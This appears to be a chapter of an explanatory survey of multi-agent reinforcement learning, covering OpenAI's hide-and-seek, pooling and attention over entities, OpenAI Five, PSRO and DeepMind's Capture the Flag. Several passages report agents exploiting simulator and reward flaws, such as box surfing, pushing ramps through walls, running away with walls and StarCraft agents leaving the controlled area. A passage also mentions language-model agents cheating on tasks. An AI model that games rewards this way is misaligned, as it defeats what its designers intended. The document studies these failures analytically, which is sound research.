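*AgentGarten* (2026) has since reproduced two of the early stages with a very different kind of learner, a pretrained AI model whose weights did not change. The model controlled one hider and one seeker, which took turns in a similar arena. They saw the arena only as generated video and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they reviewed what had gone wrong and wrote notes for the next round. The hider was building shelters by round 4 (within 20 games), and the seeker was using a ramp by round 10 (within 50 games).

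These numbers are far smaller than 25 million and 100 million, but the *AgentGarten* report warns against reading them as a measure of efficiency. The model had already learned what walls and ramps were for, whereas OpenAI's agents started from random weights. Its training data may even have included accounts of the 2019 experiment. Shelters came before ramps both times. That order would make sense if a ramp becomes useful only when there is something to climb over, but a model trained on text about forts and ramps might have tried them in that order anyway.

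## Hide-and-seek: variants, loopholes and tests of what was learned

The six stages show that competing agents learned to use boxes and ramps. Baker and colleagues also tested whether competition was necessary and whether the agents' skills were useful outside the game. Agents without opponents mostly pushed boxes around with no obvious purpose, and the skills from hide-and-seek helped surprisingly little with other tasks.

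### Rewarding novelty instead of winning

The comparison was with intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for exploring its environment. The simplest version counts how often the agent has been in each state, meaning each arrangement of the things it keeps track of, and gives more reward for states it has rarely visited. A common formula gives a reward of 1/√n for the nth visit to a state, so the reward is 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth.

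Baker and colleagues tried this with three descriptions of the state. The simplest included only the positions of the boxes on the floor, so a single agent could reach a new state only by moving a box, and it moved boxes a great deal. It moved them less when the researchers added the boxes' rotation and velocity. Agents also moved boxes far less when the researchers put one to three of them in the arena and included everything that hide-and-seek agents observe.

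The number of possible states may explain this. Suppose the counter divides the floor into 100 squares. One box has 100 possible positions, and four boxes have 100 million arrangements. If each box can also face in eight directions, there are about 400 billion. An agent can visit only a tiny fraction of these, so nearly every state it reaches is new and earns almost the same reward. Once the state includes the agent's own position and speed, the agent can reach a new one by taking a step or turning round, without touching a box.

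Researchers designed another method, random network distillation (RND), for observations that are too complex to count. As *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) explains, it uses two networks. One has random weights that never change, and it converts each observation into a list of meaningless numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers from the observations the agent has collected. The reward for observation s is the squared error of the prediction,

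r(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²,

where f is the fixed network and f̂ is the one that learns. The error is small for familiar kinds of observation and large for unfamiliar ones, so it serves as a rough measure of novelty. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, the researchers trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the smaller the error on new images of it.

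*Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (2023) describes RND as an extension of visit counting to continuous states, which can't be counted exactly. But the reward is harder to interpret than a count. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that it is a distance with no fixed scale, and that how fast it shrinks depends on how the predictor learns. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the reward can also disappear over time because the predictor becomes good at states in general. In hide-and-seek with full observations, RND did only slightly better than visit counting.

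Novelty rewards have another weakness, the noisy-TV problem. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that an agent rewarded for failing to predict what comes next is attracted to anything random. In a case from *AI Finds A Way*, an agent playing Pokémon stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new images. Its designer fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

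### Does competition scale better?

Baker and colleagues concluded that competition may scale better than intrinsic motivation as environments become more complex. They argue that visit counting works only if a person chooses the interesting part of the state, while competing agents discover for themselves what matters. The experiment supports their claim about visit counting, because a designer who makes an agent count box positions is more or less directing it to move the boxes.

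The evidence about competition is weaker. The researchers enlarged the state description, but they did not train competing and novelty-seeking agents side by side in increasingly complex worlds, which would be needed to support a claim about scaling. Other results from hide-and-seek are mixed. More varied games produced more stages, but the larger playground that Mei and colleagues tried only slowed the agents down.

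People also supervised the competing agents, though less directly, by choosing the rules and objects. They helped the novelty-seeking agents too, by starting them and the objects in one quarter of the arena so that there was more to explore.

The amount of movement is a crude measure, because an agent that drags a box around aimlessly for a whole game scores higher than a hider that pushes one a short distance into a doorway and locks it. OpenAI therefore relied partly on watching the agents, and judged that those trained in hide-and-seek behaved in ways that made more sense to people. That judgement was right, but people already know what the players are trying to do because hide-and-seek is a children's game.

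The comparison also covered only two kinds of novelty reward. Researchers have since tried others, such as the reward for regularity in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*. A method that did better than RND in a large state space would weaken the case for competition, and Baker and colleagues could not rule out such a method in 2019.

### Five tests of transfer

To find out what the agents had learned, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, observations and actions as hide-and-seek, but no opponents. OpenAI calls these "intelligence tests", though they include tasks as simple as putting boxes on marked spots.

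The researchers compared three starting points for learning each task: a network trained in hide-and-seek, a network trained by visit counting, and a network with random weights. These were the results:

| Test | What the agent had to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes move out of sight and report how many went left and right | Slightly worse than visit counting |
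| Lock and return | Find and lock a box in an arena with six rooms, then return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction from blueprint | Place a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
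| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as random weights, but slightly slower learning |

Hide-and-seek training therefore helped slightly on three of the five tests. The researchers ran each comparison only three times, or six for the blueprint task because its results varied more, so any small difference is somewhat uncertain.

The last row is the most surprising, because the agents had built shelters in millions of games yet learned to build one around a cylinder no faster than an untrained network. Both reached the same final score. The task may have been too easy to show an advantage in that score, but agents that already knew how to build shelters should at least have reached it sooner.

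The procedure may have made transfer harder. Before training on the new tasks, Baker and colleagues randomized the final layer of the policy network, which converts the network's representation of the situation into actions. The agent therefore kept most of its representation of boxes and walls but had to relearn how to act on them. This is a reasonable way to adapt a network, but it tests what the agent can relearn quickly rather than what it can already do. By contrast, the sumo wrestler in the wind test kept its whole policy and only had to stay upright.

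### Entangled skills

Baker and colleagues think the results were mixed because the agents' skills were entangled. The same network weights may determine how to push a box into a gap, when to do so during a game and how to respond to a seeker. Training that adjusts those weights for a new goal can then damage the pushing skill along with the other habits.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" suggests that hide-and-seek training helped on three of the five tests because the agents could reuse their representations of objects and places. It suggests that doing better on the other two would have required reusing whole skills, which is harder.

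This explanation fits shelter construction well, but not object counting. In the counting test the agent could not move, and the researchers froze its network and trained only a small classifier to read its memory. The agent had to keep track of things out of sight but needed no skill with boxes. The blueprint task also fits poorly, because it does involve moving boxes and hide-and-seek training still helped. The researchers did not measure entanglement directly, so it remains a plausible guess.

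The researchers also saved policies from each stage of hide-and-seek and trained each on the same five tests. Performance on the two building tasks was largely unrelated to how far the agents had progressed. This is evidence against the stages being steps towards general skill with objects. Later policies did better at the navigation tasks, which suggests that the agents' memory had improved. Performance at object counting changed between stages but showed no lasting improvement.

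So an agent that could defend a fort against ramps was no better prepared for building in general than one from an earlier stage. The phrase "tool use" in the paper's title is a fair description of the games, since a seeker that carries a ramp to a wall and climbs it is using the ramp as a tool. But when people say that an animal or a child has learned to use a tool, they usually expect it to be able to do a slightly different job with the same tool. The tests give little reason to expect that of these agents.

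Some public comments went further than the evidence. Quanta Magazine reported that Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, argued that the agents had taught themselves to make their own tools, although they had arranged boxes and ramps that OpenAI supplied. Mordatch was more careful about the transfer tests, saying it was "not actually clear" that the agents organised their knowledge as people do. Bowen Baker thought the agents were very far from anything one would consider intelligent.

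Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution can, or to produce the ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The transfer results look much more like fitting agents to one niche. OpenAI hoped that agents would learn more general skills in more diverse environments, where they would have to use the same skill in several contexts. That prediction is sensible, but hide-and-seek could not test it.

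### Games with food

Baker and colleagues also changed the game to see whether the behaviour would change. In one variant, hiders could earn extra reward by eating food in the arena. They built forts much as before, but learned to place them around the food so that they could eat it safely.

In another variant, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers expected them to build one large fort around it. Instead, the hiders trapped the seekers in a corner.

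Trapping the seekers in a corner probably takes less work than building a fort around the food, because a corner already has two walls and the seekers are smaller than a food store. It is also a better example of emergence in the strong sense than anything in the first four stages of the standard game, because the designers had predicted that the hiders would build a fort. The reward required only that the food stay safe. Unlike box surfing, the strategy does not depend on odd physics, and a person could use it with real boxes.

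### Loopholes in the physics

In early versions of the game, the floor had no boundary. *AI Finds A Way* recounts that hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. OpenAI then enclosed the play area and added the penalty for leaving it. In that account, the hiders always won this way, but OpenAI wrote in captions reproduced by Packt Hub that endless running happened "in rare cases" when there was no penalty. The two accounts may describe different versions of the arena.

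Both teams found ways to misuse ramps. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the simulated wall, so nobody could use it again. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air, according to an OpenAI post that The Sociable reprinted.

Competition is good at exposing such flaws because each team keeps blocking the other's ordinary ways of winning, as the hiders did when they locked the ramps. The number of games also helps, because an accident that happens once in a million games will happen about 458 times in 458 million, giving the training algorithm many chances to reinforce it.

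Agents without opponents also find loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* describes researchers who searched for as many different ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to walk. They had removed the usual rule that restarts the simulation when the robot falls. The robot fell over and moved along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. Any method that tries enough behaviours and rewards the results can find a loophole. Competition adds pressure to keep searching after an ordinary solution has worked.

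*AI Finds A Way* separates flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, but how a flaw is classified depends partly on how people fix it. In a StarCraft experiment, agents learned to run out of the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI, which was quite competent, then took over and won their battles. The researchers changed the area's boundary, so this counts as a flaw in the environment, but it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if they had penalized the agents for leaving. The endless running in hide-and-seek was partly each kind, since OpenAI changed both the arena and the reward.

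### When a loophole counts as an innovation

The training algorithm reinforced climbing a ramp and surfing on a box because both led to more reward. People tend to call an unintended strategy an innovation if they like it and a bug if they don't, but that distinction did not affect training.

One test of a strategy is whether it would work outside the simulator. This is the right test for someone who wants to train robots, and box surfing and pushing a ramp through a solid wall both fail it. It is less suitable for studying autocurricula, because the agents cannot know which of their world's laws are mistakes. The parasites that made Ray's Tierra experiment famous also exploited a peculiarity of their computer.

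For an autocurriculum, it seems more useful to ask how a strategy affects the rest of the game. Box surfing and endless running both exploited things the designers had overlooked, but box surfing was an innovation by this standard because hiders could learn a defence against it, which became the sixth stage. Endless running was a dead end because it left the seekers with nothing useful to learn. Pushing ramps out of the arena would have been nearly as bad if hiders had done it reliably. A seeker needs a ramp to get onto a box, so without ramps neither box surfing nor the defence against it would have developed.

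Baker and colleagues nevertheless list box surfing among the unwanted behaviours, and say that finding ways to build environments without them is an important problem. The same problem arises when language-model agents find ways to cheat on their tasks. People can patch each flaw as it appears in a small arena they can watch, but this becomes harder as the environment gets larger and the agents find more ways to use it.

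### A game with an end

Baker and colleagues present hide-and-seek as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that its strategies are inherently limited, and that agents in the existing game will probably not get past the six stages. They had wrongly expected progress to end once before, after stage four. But a few boxes and ramps allow only a limited number of strategies, and once the hiders have locked everything, it is hard to think of a seventh stage that would not require another flaw in the physics.

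The hide-and-seek researchers expected to get further by extending the environment, and released its code so that others could try. Baker told Quanta Magazine that increasing the number of agents to tens, hundreds or thousands would also add complexity, though it would take far more computing power. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) instead keeps changing the task, using a model that can interpret video to choose what the agents practise next.

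### Later versions

OpenAI released the game but not the system it used to train the agents. When Mei and colleagues set out to reproduce the results in 2023, they first tried existing open-source training systems, but none could run the experiment at the necessary scale. This probably explains why full replications are rare and why most later versions changed the game or made it smaller.

*Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) appeared a month after OpenAI's paper. Its agents received images instead of the positions of objects, and trained with PPO for 8 million steps. OpenAI's agents needed about 4,000 times as many steps to reach ramp defence, so a project of this size could study how agents hide and search but was unlikely to repeat OpenAI's whole sequence of strategies.

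Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, let the agents fly. This made ramps pointless, so the researchers replaced them with doors and windows that hiders could block. They report that agents learned to chase, and that they learned to build shelters after about 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in OpenAI's experiment.

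The comparison that makes Kamal and colleagues' agents look 11 times faster at learning than OpenAI's is wrong, because it counts OpenAI's 25 million games as steps. At 240 steps per game, OpenAI's agents took 6 billion steps, which makes the new agents look about 2,600 times faster. But the new agents were learning something much easier. Kamal and colleagues rewarded hiders for closing a door or window, and trained them on four levels of increasing difficulty. Without the levels, the hiders learned only to run away in the 3.3 million steps the researchers allowed.

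Sealing a room is therefore not emergent behaviour in this version, even in the weak sense, because the agents were rewarded specifically for it. The researchers also count flying up through a window as equivalent to using a ramp, which is a loose comparison. Their experiment does show how much rewarding the desired behaviour directly can reduce training. Baker and colleagues suspected that their own agents needed so many games because the reward for hiding was so indirectly related to building a fort. A designer can shorten the process by rewarding fort building itself, but must already have thought of that strategy.

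Prior knowledge lets the pretrained agents in *AgentGarten* partly avoid this choice. They also write notes between rounds, keeping each lesson in a separate file that can contain code. After one seeker's jump fell short, for instance, it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. A written lesson like that is easy to separate from the rest of what the agent knows, a quality that Baker and colleagues thought their agents' skills lacked. The five old tests could help show whether such notes transfer better. Researchers could give one agent the notes from hide-and-seek and another an empty library, then ask both to build a shelter around a cylinder.

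## How the networks handle a changing number of objects

One game of hide-and-seek may have two agents and three boxes, and the next may have six agents and nine boxes. The same network handles both, even though an ordinary layer accepts only a fixed number of inputs. Such a layer computes y = Wx, where x is the list of inputs and W is a grid of weights with one column for each input. If two coordinates describe each box, three boxes give six inputs and nine boxes give 18, so a layer built for six has no weights for the other 12.

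The simplest solution is to reserve space for nine boxes and fill the unused places with zeros. But boxes have no natural order, so the same nine boxes can be listed in 362,880 orders, each giving a different x. The layer has separate weights for each place in the list, so what it learns about a box in place 1 does not carry over to an identical box in place 7.

Researchers call each object in such a world, including the other agents, an entity. Entity aggregation combines the descriptions of any number of entities into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers).

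### Pooling

A function f is permutation invariant if reordering its inputs never changes the result:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)) for every reordering π.

The usual way to build such a function is

f(X) = ρ(pool of φ(x) over every x in X).

Here φ is a small network that encodes each entity separately, using the same weights for all of them. Pooling combines the encodings element by element, with an operation whose result doesn't depend on their order, such as a maximum or a sum. A second network, ρ, turns the pooled vector into the output the agent needs.

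Suppose φ encodes three boxes as (1, 4), (3, 2) and (2, 0). The largest first number is 3 and the largest second number is 4, so max pooling gives (3, 4) in whatever order the boxes come. Now add a fourth box, encoded as (2, 3):

| Boxes | Maximum | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4), (3, 2), (2, 0) | (3, 4) | (2, 2) | (6, 6) |
| The same three and (2, 3) | (3, 4) | (2, 2.25) | (8, 9) |

The maximum stays the same, so ρ receives the same input for three boxes as for four. The sum and the average both change, but the average would not if the fourth box were (2, 2).

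Max pooling also discards the information about which numbers came from the same box. No box in the example has the encoding (3, 4). If the first number stood for closeness and the second for size, ρ could tell that some box is close and some box is large, but not whether they are the same box.

A longer encoding can fix much of this. For example, φ could divide the floor into 100 squares and output a 1 for the square containing the box and a 0 for every other square. Max pooling then marks all the occupied squares and ρ can count them, though two boxes in one square still count as one. However, training may not find an encoding like this.

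Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved in *Deep Sets* that the sum version can represent every permutation-invariant function if the entities come from a countable collection (one whose members you could number 1, 2, 3 and so on). Each such function has the form ρ(Σφ(x)) for some φ and ρ. For example, if there are only three possible objects and φ gives them the codes 1, 2 and 4, a sum of 5 can only come from the objects with codes 1 and 4. Since each sum identifies exactly one set, ρ can return any answer for that set.

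Positions in a game are continuous and therefore uncountable. For uncountable elements, Zaheer and colleagues could prove the result only for sets of a fixed size. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) gives a version in which the formula can approximate continuous functions on such sets as closely as one likes. The difference between countable and uncountable positions probably matters little in practice, since computers store positions to finite precision. A bigger limitation is that the theorem guarantees that a suitable φ and ρ exist, but not that training will find them.

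In one experiment, Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up at most ten digits, then tested them on as many as 100. Their network was much more accurate on the longer lists than an LSTM and another recurrent network, both of which read the digits one at a time. The task suited their network unusually well, because it sums its encodings of the digits and the right answer was also a sum.

### Comparing entities before pooling

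Pooling makes it hard to capture relations between entities, because φ encodes each entity without information about the others. For instance, a ramp is useful to a seeker if it is near the wall of a fort, but determining that requires the positions of both the ramp and the wall.

Zaheer and colleagues also studied layers that return one output for each entity. They looked at the simple case where a single number xᵢ describes each entity, and required that reordering the inputs should reorder the outputs in the same way. They proved that an ordinary layer does this only if it has the form

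yᵢ = σ(λxᵢ + γ Σⱼ xⱼ),

where λ and γ are weights and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Every entity is combined with the same total, so a box beside a ramp and a box across the arena receive identical information about that ramp.

Self-attention removes this restriction by letting each entity weight the others differently. The layer computes three vectors for each entity i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight that entity i gives to entity j is

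aᵢⱼ = e^(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₗ e^(qᵢ·kₗ),

and the output for entity i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. (Most versions also scale the products qᵢ·kⱼ.) Suppose a box has the query (2, 0), and the keys are (1, 0) for a ramp, (0, 1) for a seeker and (0.5, 0.5) for another box. Leaving out the box's own key, the products are 2, 0 and 1, and the weights come to 67%, 9% and 24%. The box's new vector therefore contains mostly information about the ramp, and pooling can then preserve the fact that a box is next to a ramp.

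The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of entities. Ten entities need 100 comparisons, while 189, the most that OpenAI Five could observe, would need 35,721.

### OpenAI Five, step by step

OpenAI Five used pooling to summarise the game and attention only to choose targets. Its input list had places for 189 units. Each team had places for five heroes, 30 creeps, 21 buildings, 30 wards (objects that players put down, mostly to watch an area) and a courier, and the other 15 places were for neutral units. Berner and colleagues filled empty places with zeros. When too many units of one kind were visible, the list included only those closest to OpenAI Five's own heroes. The input therefore had a fixed length even before pooling, and the main benefit of pooling was that units of the same kind could share an encoder.

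A shared layer that turns the 43 continuous numbers describing each creep into 128 new ones needs 43 × 128 = 5,504 weights, while separate layers for 30 creeps would need 165,120. More importantly, anything the shared layer learns from one badly wounded creep applies to all the others.

Some sets contained other sets. Each hero, for example, had up to six abilities, 16 items and ten modifiers, which are temporary effects such as being slowed down. The network encoded and pooled these first, added the results to the hero's description, and then encoded and pooled the heroes. It used the same ability, item and modifier encoders for allied and enemy heroes, so what it learned about an item carried by a teammate also helped when an enemy carried it.

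Berner and colleagues call this repeated step "Process Set". In a network diagram dated August 6, about five weeks into the training run, OpenAI (2018) labels the pooling "max-pool" for abilities, items, modifiers, objects on the ground and every group of units. The final network very probably pooled sets in the same way, because OpenAI produced it from this one by surgery.

The network joined the pooled sets and information about the map and the clock into a single vector for the state of the game. It added the encoding of one hero to indicate which hero that copy of the network controlled. The five copies then shared the first 25% of the vector by taking the maximum at each position across all five. For example, if the copies had 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 at one position, all five continued with 0.9. In the August diagram, the copies shared 512 of 2,048 numbers this way, and each kept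 its own values for the rest.

An earlier diagram from OpenAI (2018), dated June 6, shows max pooling over sets but no pooling across heroes. At that point every copy of the network received each unit's distance from all the heroes. By August each copy received only the distance from its own hero, which may be why OpenAI added a way for the copies to share information. Berner and colleagues did not test whether the inputs that differed between heroes were needed.

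The combined vector went into the LSTM, which chose an action such as attacking or casting a spell. Many actions also need a target, and a pooled vector is poorly suited to picking out one creep among 30, so the network also kept each unit's separate encoding, which bypassed the LSTM. The LSTM's output supplied a query and the units' encodings the keys, and the product of the query and each key determined that unit's probability of becoming the target. The chosen action adjusted the keys, since a healing spell and an attack need different targets. This took only 189 comparisons because there was one query instead of one per unit.

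Teleporting had its own target output. Heroes teleport rarely, and they do it to cross the map rather than to fight. Berner and colleagues expected that a shared output would learn mostly from combat spells, which heroes cast much more often, and would learn little about teleporting.

### Neural MMO borrows the shortcut

The original Neural MMO network encoded each visible agent as 32 numbers, then used max pooling, which keeps the largest value at each of the 32 positions across all the agents. Suarez and colleagues acknowledged that attention might seem more conventional, but cited OpenAI Five as evidence that max pooling might be enough. They were unsure whether this was true at their own scale, and chose max pooling for simplicity.

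The network didn't need to pool the tiles around an agent, because they always formed a 15-by-15 square in the same order. It joined the 225 tile descriptions together instead. Each description included the number of agents on the tile, which restored the count that max pooling can lose. Suarez and colleagues included this number for convenience, and noted that some networks might be unable to work it out from the list of agents.

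In their main experiments, Suarez and colleagues used a fixed rule that aimed every attack at the agent with the lowest health, rather than copying OpenAI Five's method of choosing targets. The agents therefore learned how to fight but not whom to attack. Suarez and colleagues wrote that learning to choose targets would require attention, which they tried only in preliminary experiments.

### Attention against pooling in hide-and-seek

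Baker and colleagues applied self-attention to the observations. Their network had a separate encoder for each type of entity, such as boxes or ramps. It joined each entity's description to the agent's own before encoding it, which made it easier to represent relationships such as the distance to a box. The self-attention layer had four "heads", which are sets of queries, keys and values that work in parallel. A mask excluded anything the agent could not see. The network then averaged the entities' vectors, instead of taking the maximum, and passed the result to an LSTM.

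Language models use the same kind of attention but add information about each word's place in the sequence, because word order matters. Baker and colleagues left out this sequence information because boxes have no order.

They also trained a network that only encoded and pooled the entities, with about the same number of weights. It too reached ramp defence, the fourth stage, but needed more games than the attention network. The attention network took slightly longer in real time because it required more computation for each decision. Attention was therefore helpful but not necessary for the first four stages. The comparison ended there, so it does not show whether the pooling network would have discovered box surfing.

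Which design is better depends partly on how fast the simulator runs. Needing fewer games is a large advantage when the simulator is slow, but a smaller one with the much faster simulators that researchers have built since 2019.

Baker and colleagues also tested the agents with more hiders or ramps than in training, which had used at most three hiders and two ramps. The hiders' reward fell only gradually with four to six hiders or with three or four ramps. Some decline was inevitable, because the whole team loses reward if any hider is seen, and the hiders have to secure every extra ramp. So the learned strategy, not only the network's input format, could handle moderately larger games.

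Handling new types of object took slightly more work. For the test where agents placed boxes on marked sites, the researchers added an untrained encoder for the sites and fed its output into the existing attention layer.

### Transformers over entities

Later work has used attention more heavily. *Entity-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents RogueNet, a transformer whose inputs are the entities in a game. Transformers, which Tseng and colleagues also used for their Go program, stack several layers of self-attention. RogueNet first converts entities of every type into vectors of the same length, so that they can all attend to one another. It can then pass each entity's final vector, without pooling, straight to the part of the network that chooses that entity's action, so one network can control any number of units. RogueNet chooses targets with queries and keys, as OpenAI Five did.

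RogueNet came with free training software because standard reinforcement-learning tools expected observations of a fixed size. Researchers who wanted to use lists of entities had to modify those tools heavily or compress the game into an image.

The same work gives a formula for how much computation the network needs. According to the formula, comparisons between entities account for most of the computation only when there are several times as many entities as numbers in each vector. The hide-and-seek vectors had 128 numbers, so that would take many hundreds of entities. Baker and colleagues had at most 17, so the extra layers applied to each entity, rather than the comparisons, probably made their attention network slower.

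### What the agents did not have to discover

Hide-and-seek agents receive input that the designers have already divided into objects and sorted by type, so they do not have to learn that the sides of a box belong to one object, or that two boxes are the same kind of object. The input does not include what the objects are for, so the agents had to discover that boxes can block a doorway and that ramps lead over walls.

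RogueNet's results give a rough idea of how much computation a list of entities saves. On 16 simple video games, it performed about as well as a standard network that learned from images, with roughly a fiftieth of the weights and between a thirtieth and a six-hundredth of the computation. The image network had to identify the objects in each image, whereas RogueNet received them as a list. The comparison slightly favours RogueNet because its list sometimes included objects that were off the screen.

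Fort building is still emergent in the weak sense, but the experiment cannot show that competition leads agents to form the concept of an object, because the designers supplied most of that concept.

OpenAI Five received even more help. Scripts used visible information to estimate how many creeps were attacking a unit and when a projectile would arrive, and its observations included these estimates. When an enemy hero went out of sight, the observations repeated its last known details and gave the time since it was last visible, so the LSTM did not have to store them.

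In hide-and-seek, the policy received no input about hidden objects, so any memory of them had to come from the LSTM. Agents from the running-and-chasing stage were much better than a network with random weights at reporting where hidden boxes had gone. Both networks had the same design, so the trained agents must have learned this in training. Agents from later stages had lost the ability.

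## DeepMind's populations: Capture the Flag, AlphaStar and XLand

OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents learned almost entirely by playing with and against copies of one network. Copies tend to share bad habits, such as OpenAI Five's early avoidance of Roshan, so no opponent in training punishes them. From 2017 DeepMind instead trained many different agents together, first in fixed games and later in program-generated worlds and games.

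### Choosing a mixture of opponents

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured how much agents come to depend on the particular opponent they train with. They trained pairs of agents to play laser tag, in which a player scores by hitting the other twice with a beam of light, and repeated the training several times, changing only the random numbers. On a small map, agents that had trained together scored 30.4 points between them, while pairs from different runs scored 20.0, a loss of 34%. On the largest map the loss was 72%. The loss was almost zero in two games that needed little coordination, including one about collecting apples.

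Their remedy is called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is any procedure that finds a good reply to given opponents, and Lanctot and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The method repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies found so far against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture, which gives the probability of meeting each policy as an opponent.
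3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

Several older methods differ only in the second step. A simple form of self-play puts all the weight on the latest policy, while fictitious play weights all the policies equally. A faster, approximate version of PSRO cut the loss in laser tag from 34% to 5.5% on the small map, and from 72% to 15% on the largest. Its agents scored slightly less with their own training partners, which seems an acceptable trade-off. In a simplified form of poker, PSRO won more from weak opponents than a version of fictitious play did, but ended up easier to exploit.

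The obvious mixture to train against is the Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can beat on average. Balduzzi and colleagues found a problem with it. Suppose a population contains weak versions of rock, paper and scissors, which gain only 0.25 when they win, and that a stronger version of paper is possible:

| Choice | Against weak rock | Against weak paper | Against weak scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
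| Weak rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Weak paper | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Weak scissors | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong paper | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The Nash equilibrium of the three weak agents is an equal mixture. Strong paper averages 0 against it, the same as weak paper, so training against the mixture gives no incentive to discover strong paper, even though it would be useful against an opponent who plays too much rock.

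Balduzzi and colleagues therefore train each agent in the equilibrium only against those it beats or draws with. Weak paper then practises against weak rock, and can double its winnings by becoming strong paper. Training agents on their weaknesses would make the population less varied, because rock that trains against paper becomes more like scissors.

They measure this variety as

d = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(i, j), 0),

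where pᵢ is agent i's weight in the equilibrium and φ(i, j) is its payoff against agent j. For the three weak agents, d is 3 × 0.25 / 9, or about 0.08. For three strong ones with payoffs of 1, it is 0.33. If one agent beats all the others, d is zero, however differently the losers behave.

This method did better than the alternatives in both resource games that Balduzzi and colleagues tried. However, plain self-play was represented only by its final agent. When they included all its earlier agents, it slightly outperformed the Nash and equal-weight methods in one of the games, so part of the benefit came from having a collection of agents. The new method can also fill a population with narrow specialists, each with a trick that works against a single opponent.

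Filling in the results table also takes a lot of computation. With 100 policies per player, a two-player game has 10,000 pairings to test and a four-player game has 100 million combinations. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aim to reduce such computational demands. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) presents another variant. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), large language models write the policies as code, which people can read more easily than network weights.

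### Thirty agents play Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take the flag from each other's base and carry it home, and a team can score only while its own flag is safe. A player tagged by an opponent drops the flag and is sent back to base. Each training game lasted five minutes, with two players per team and a new, randomly generated map.

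Each agent had its own network and saw only the image on its screen and the game's points. The system chose teammates and opponents of similar skill from the population, so no agent could rely on a fixed partner.

Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, because wins were too rare to learn from. OpenAI solved the same problem in Dota 2 by setting the value of each event by hand, but Jaderberg and colleagues let these values evolve. Quake awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and every agent had its own list of what each event was worth. Reinforcement learning improved the agent's play according to its list. From time to time the system compared two agents, and if one was clearly weaker, the system replaced its network, list and training settings with copies of the stronger one's. Each copied value then had a small chance of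 rising or falling by 20%.

The agents' reward lists changed over 450,000 games. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them score both doubled. The agents also spent more time defending their base. Agents trained by ordinary self-play with Quake's standard points levelled off below the strong human players, whereas the evolved population became much better than them. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the population, because the best agents also had a more elaborate network with two memories running at different speeds.

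The researchers then invited 40 people with experience of similar games to play in mixed teams. A pair of people captured 16 fewer flags per game, on average, than a pair of agents. The only people who beat two agents had an agent as a teammate, and their chance of winning was about 5%. But the agents fired at a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and hit 80% of the time, compared with 48%. With their accuracy reduced to the human level, the agents won less often, but still more often than the people did. The people had also played only two practice games and could not talk to one another.

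Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, did much better. On one fixed, complicated map, they studied the agents' preferred routes and drew their own maps. After six hours they could win consistently by avoiding those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time, even after 12 hours of practice. Varied training had made the agents hard to beat in unfamiliar places. But the agents could not change their habits when someone learned to exploit them, and OpenAI's wrestlers had the same weakness.

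### Did the agents understand the game?

To find out what the agents had learned, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about the game, some of them about the past or future, such as "Do I have the flag?" They then trained simple classifiers to answer the questions from the activity inside an agent's network. On whether both flags were away from their bases, the classifier scored 91%, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 70% with an agent trained by ordinary self-play.

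One unit in the network was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. This information was scattered across the network after about 45,000 games, and a single unit represented it clearly by about 200,000. Nobody had trained the agents to answer such questions, so the concepts emerged in the weak sense. But like the decoders for OpenAI Five's memory, the classifiers do not show that the agents used the information when choosing actions.

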